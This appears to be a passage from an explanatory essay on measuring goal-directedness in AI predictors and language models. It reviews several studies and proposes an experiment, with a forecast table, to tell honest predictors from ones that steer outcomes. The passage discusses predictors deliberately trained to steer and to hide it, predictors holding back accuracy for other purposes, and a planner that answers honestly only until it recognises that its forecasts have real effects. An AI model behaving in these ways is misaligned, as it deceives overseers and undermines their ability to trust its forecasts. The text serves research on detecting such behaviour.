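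Reversing the firm's rule, as in the rough test of agency described earlier, would distinguish the two predictors, because only a predictor that wanted safe pumps would change its estimates. The standard score would not show this difference, because consistently preventing an outcome scores as high as consistently causing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, under which the honest predictor's score would change from 0.69 to −0.69 while the other predictor's stayed at 0.69. They leave combining their measure with changes like the rule reversal to future work.

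The paper's own tests used agents in a grid of 40 squares, and the score fell as the agents acted more randomly. For language models, it is a problem to choose which outcome to score. If the outcome is the model's own text, any model that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score, so that score is not evidence about its goals.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the use of an ability from the ability itself:

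goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using measurements that were often slightly wrong. If random towers average 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75 because it achieved three quarters of the possible gain. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. None was clearly making full use of its abilities on this task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

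This measures how hard a model pursues a goal in its instructions, while the worry about predictors is that they may pursue a goal nobody gave them. The method could be adapted to compare a predictor's accuracy on equally hard questions when people will use its answers and when nobody will. If it is less accurate when people will use them, it may be holding back for some other purpose.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in grid worlds and checked whether its internal activity contained information about its goal. The agent's performance held steady when the grid changed without becoming harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals distracted it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose reading three properties from a model's internal activity: how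 rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how long it persists with a goal. They have not yet tested the idea.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The honest predictor with the maximum score gives that criticism some support. But resolving the dispute about predictors doesn't require a general measure, because the dispute is about whether a predictor's estimates change depending on the effects they would have.

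### An experiment that could separate the positions

Researchers could test this with matched groups of predictors with the same design, starting weights and amount of data. Simulated firms would use the forecasts, so the researchers would know the exact effect of each one.

- The first group learns only from a fixed archive.
- The second also learns from the outcomes of its own published forecasts, through ordinary refitting.
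- The third goes through repeated selection for the best scores in use.
- The fourth is a check on the test itself. The researchers deliberately train these predictors to steer outcomes and to hide it on ordinary questions.

All groups would also need records of how firms reacted to other forecasters, to work out the effects of a forecast. The researchers would then stop all training and ask every predictor for some forecasts that would stay sealed and others that would go to one of two firms. At firm A, a pump's chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.4p after a forecast of p, as in the earlier maintenance example. At firm B, it is 0.4 + 0.4p. The self-consistent forecasts are 33% and 67%, so the sealed questions would use pumps with those chances of failing.

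| Type of predictor | Sealed, 33% pump | Sealed, 67% pump | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Always 8 points too low | 25% | 59% | 25% | 59% |
| Maximises its score | 33% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Wants few failures | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Sealed questions let the researchers distinguish ordinary errors from steering, and the second firm lets them distinguish a predictor whose goal is a good score from one whose goal is working pumps. They could make both distinctions from the forecasts alone, without waiting for any pumps to fail.

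Bengio and colleagues would expect the first group to match the honest row, apart from ordinary errors. Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that strong enough selection would push the third group toward the score-maximising row, while refitting should keep the second group close to the honest row. The LessWrong essay suggests that even the first group might start to steer as its predictors became more capable, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with predictors of several sizes. Training half of each group on labelled records would also test contextualization.

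The fourth position, that the agent is the predictor and user combined, needs a separate test. The researchers could put an honest predictor from the first group into the pump firm's planning program and then change the goal written in the code. If the commenter is right, the program's actions should follow the new goal, and the predictor's answers to the same questions should not change.

If all 30 predictors in the first group passed, that would be good evidence only against a failure rate above about 10%. Finding a one-in-a-million flaw this way would require far too many predictors to be practical. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, so even 30 predictors of that size would take about 600,000 hours.

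A planner that recognised the simulation could also answer honestly until its forecasts had real effects. The fourth group would show how often the test misses predictors that researchers have trained to hide, although a planner that arose without such training might hide differently. Giving some forecasts real but harmless effects, such as deciding how engineers maintain pumps on a test stand, would make the test harder to recognise.
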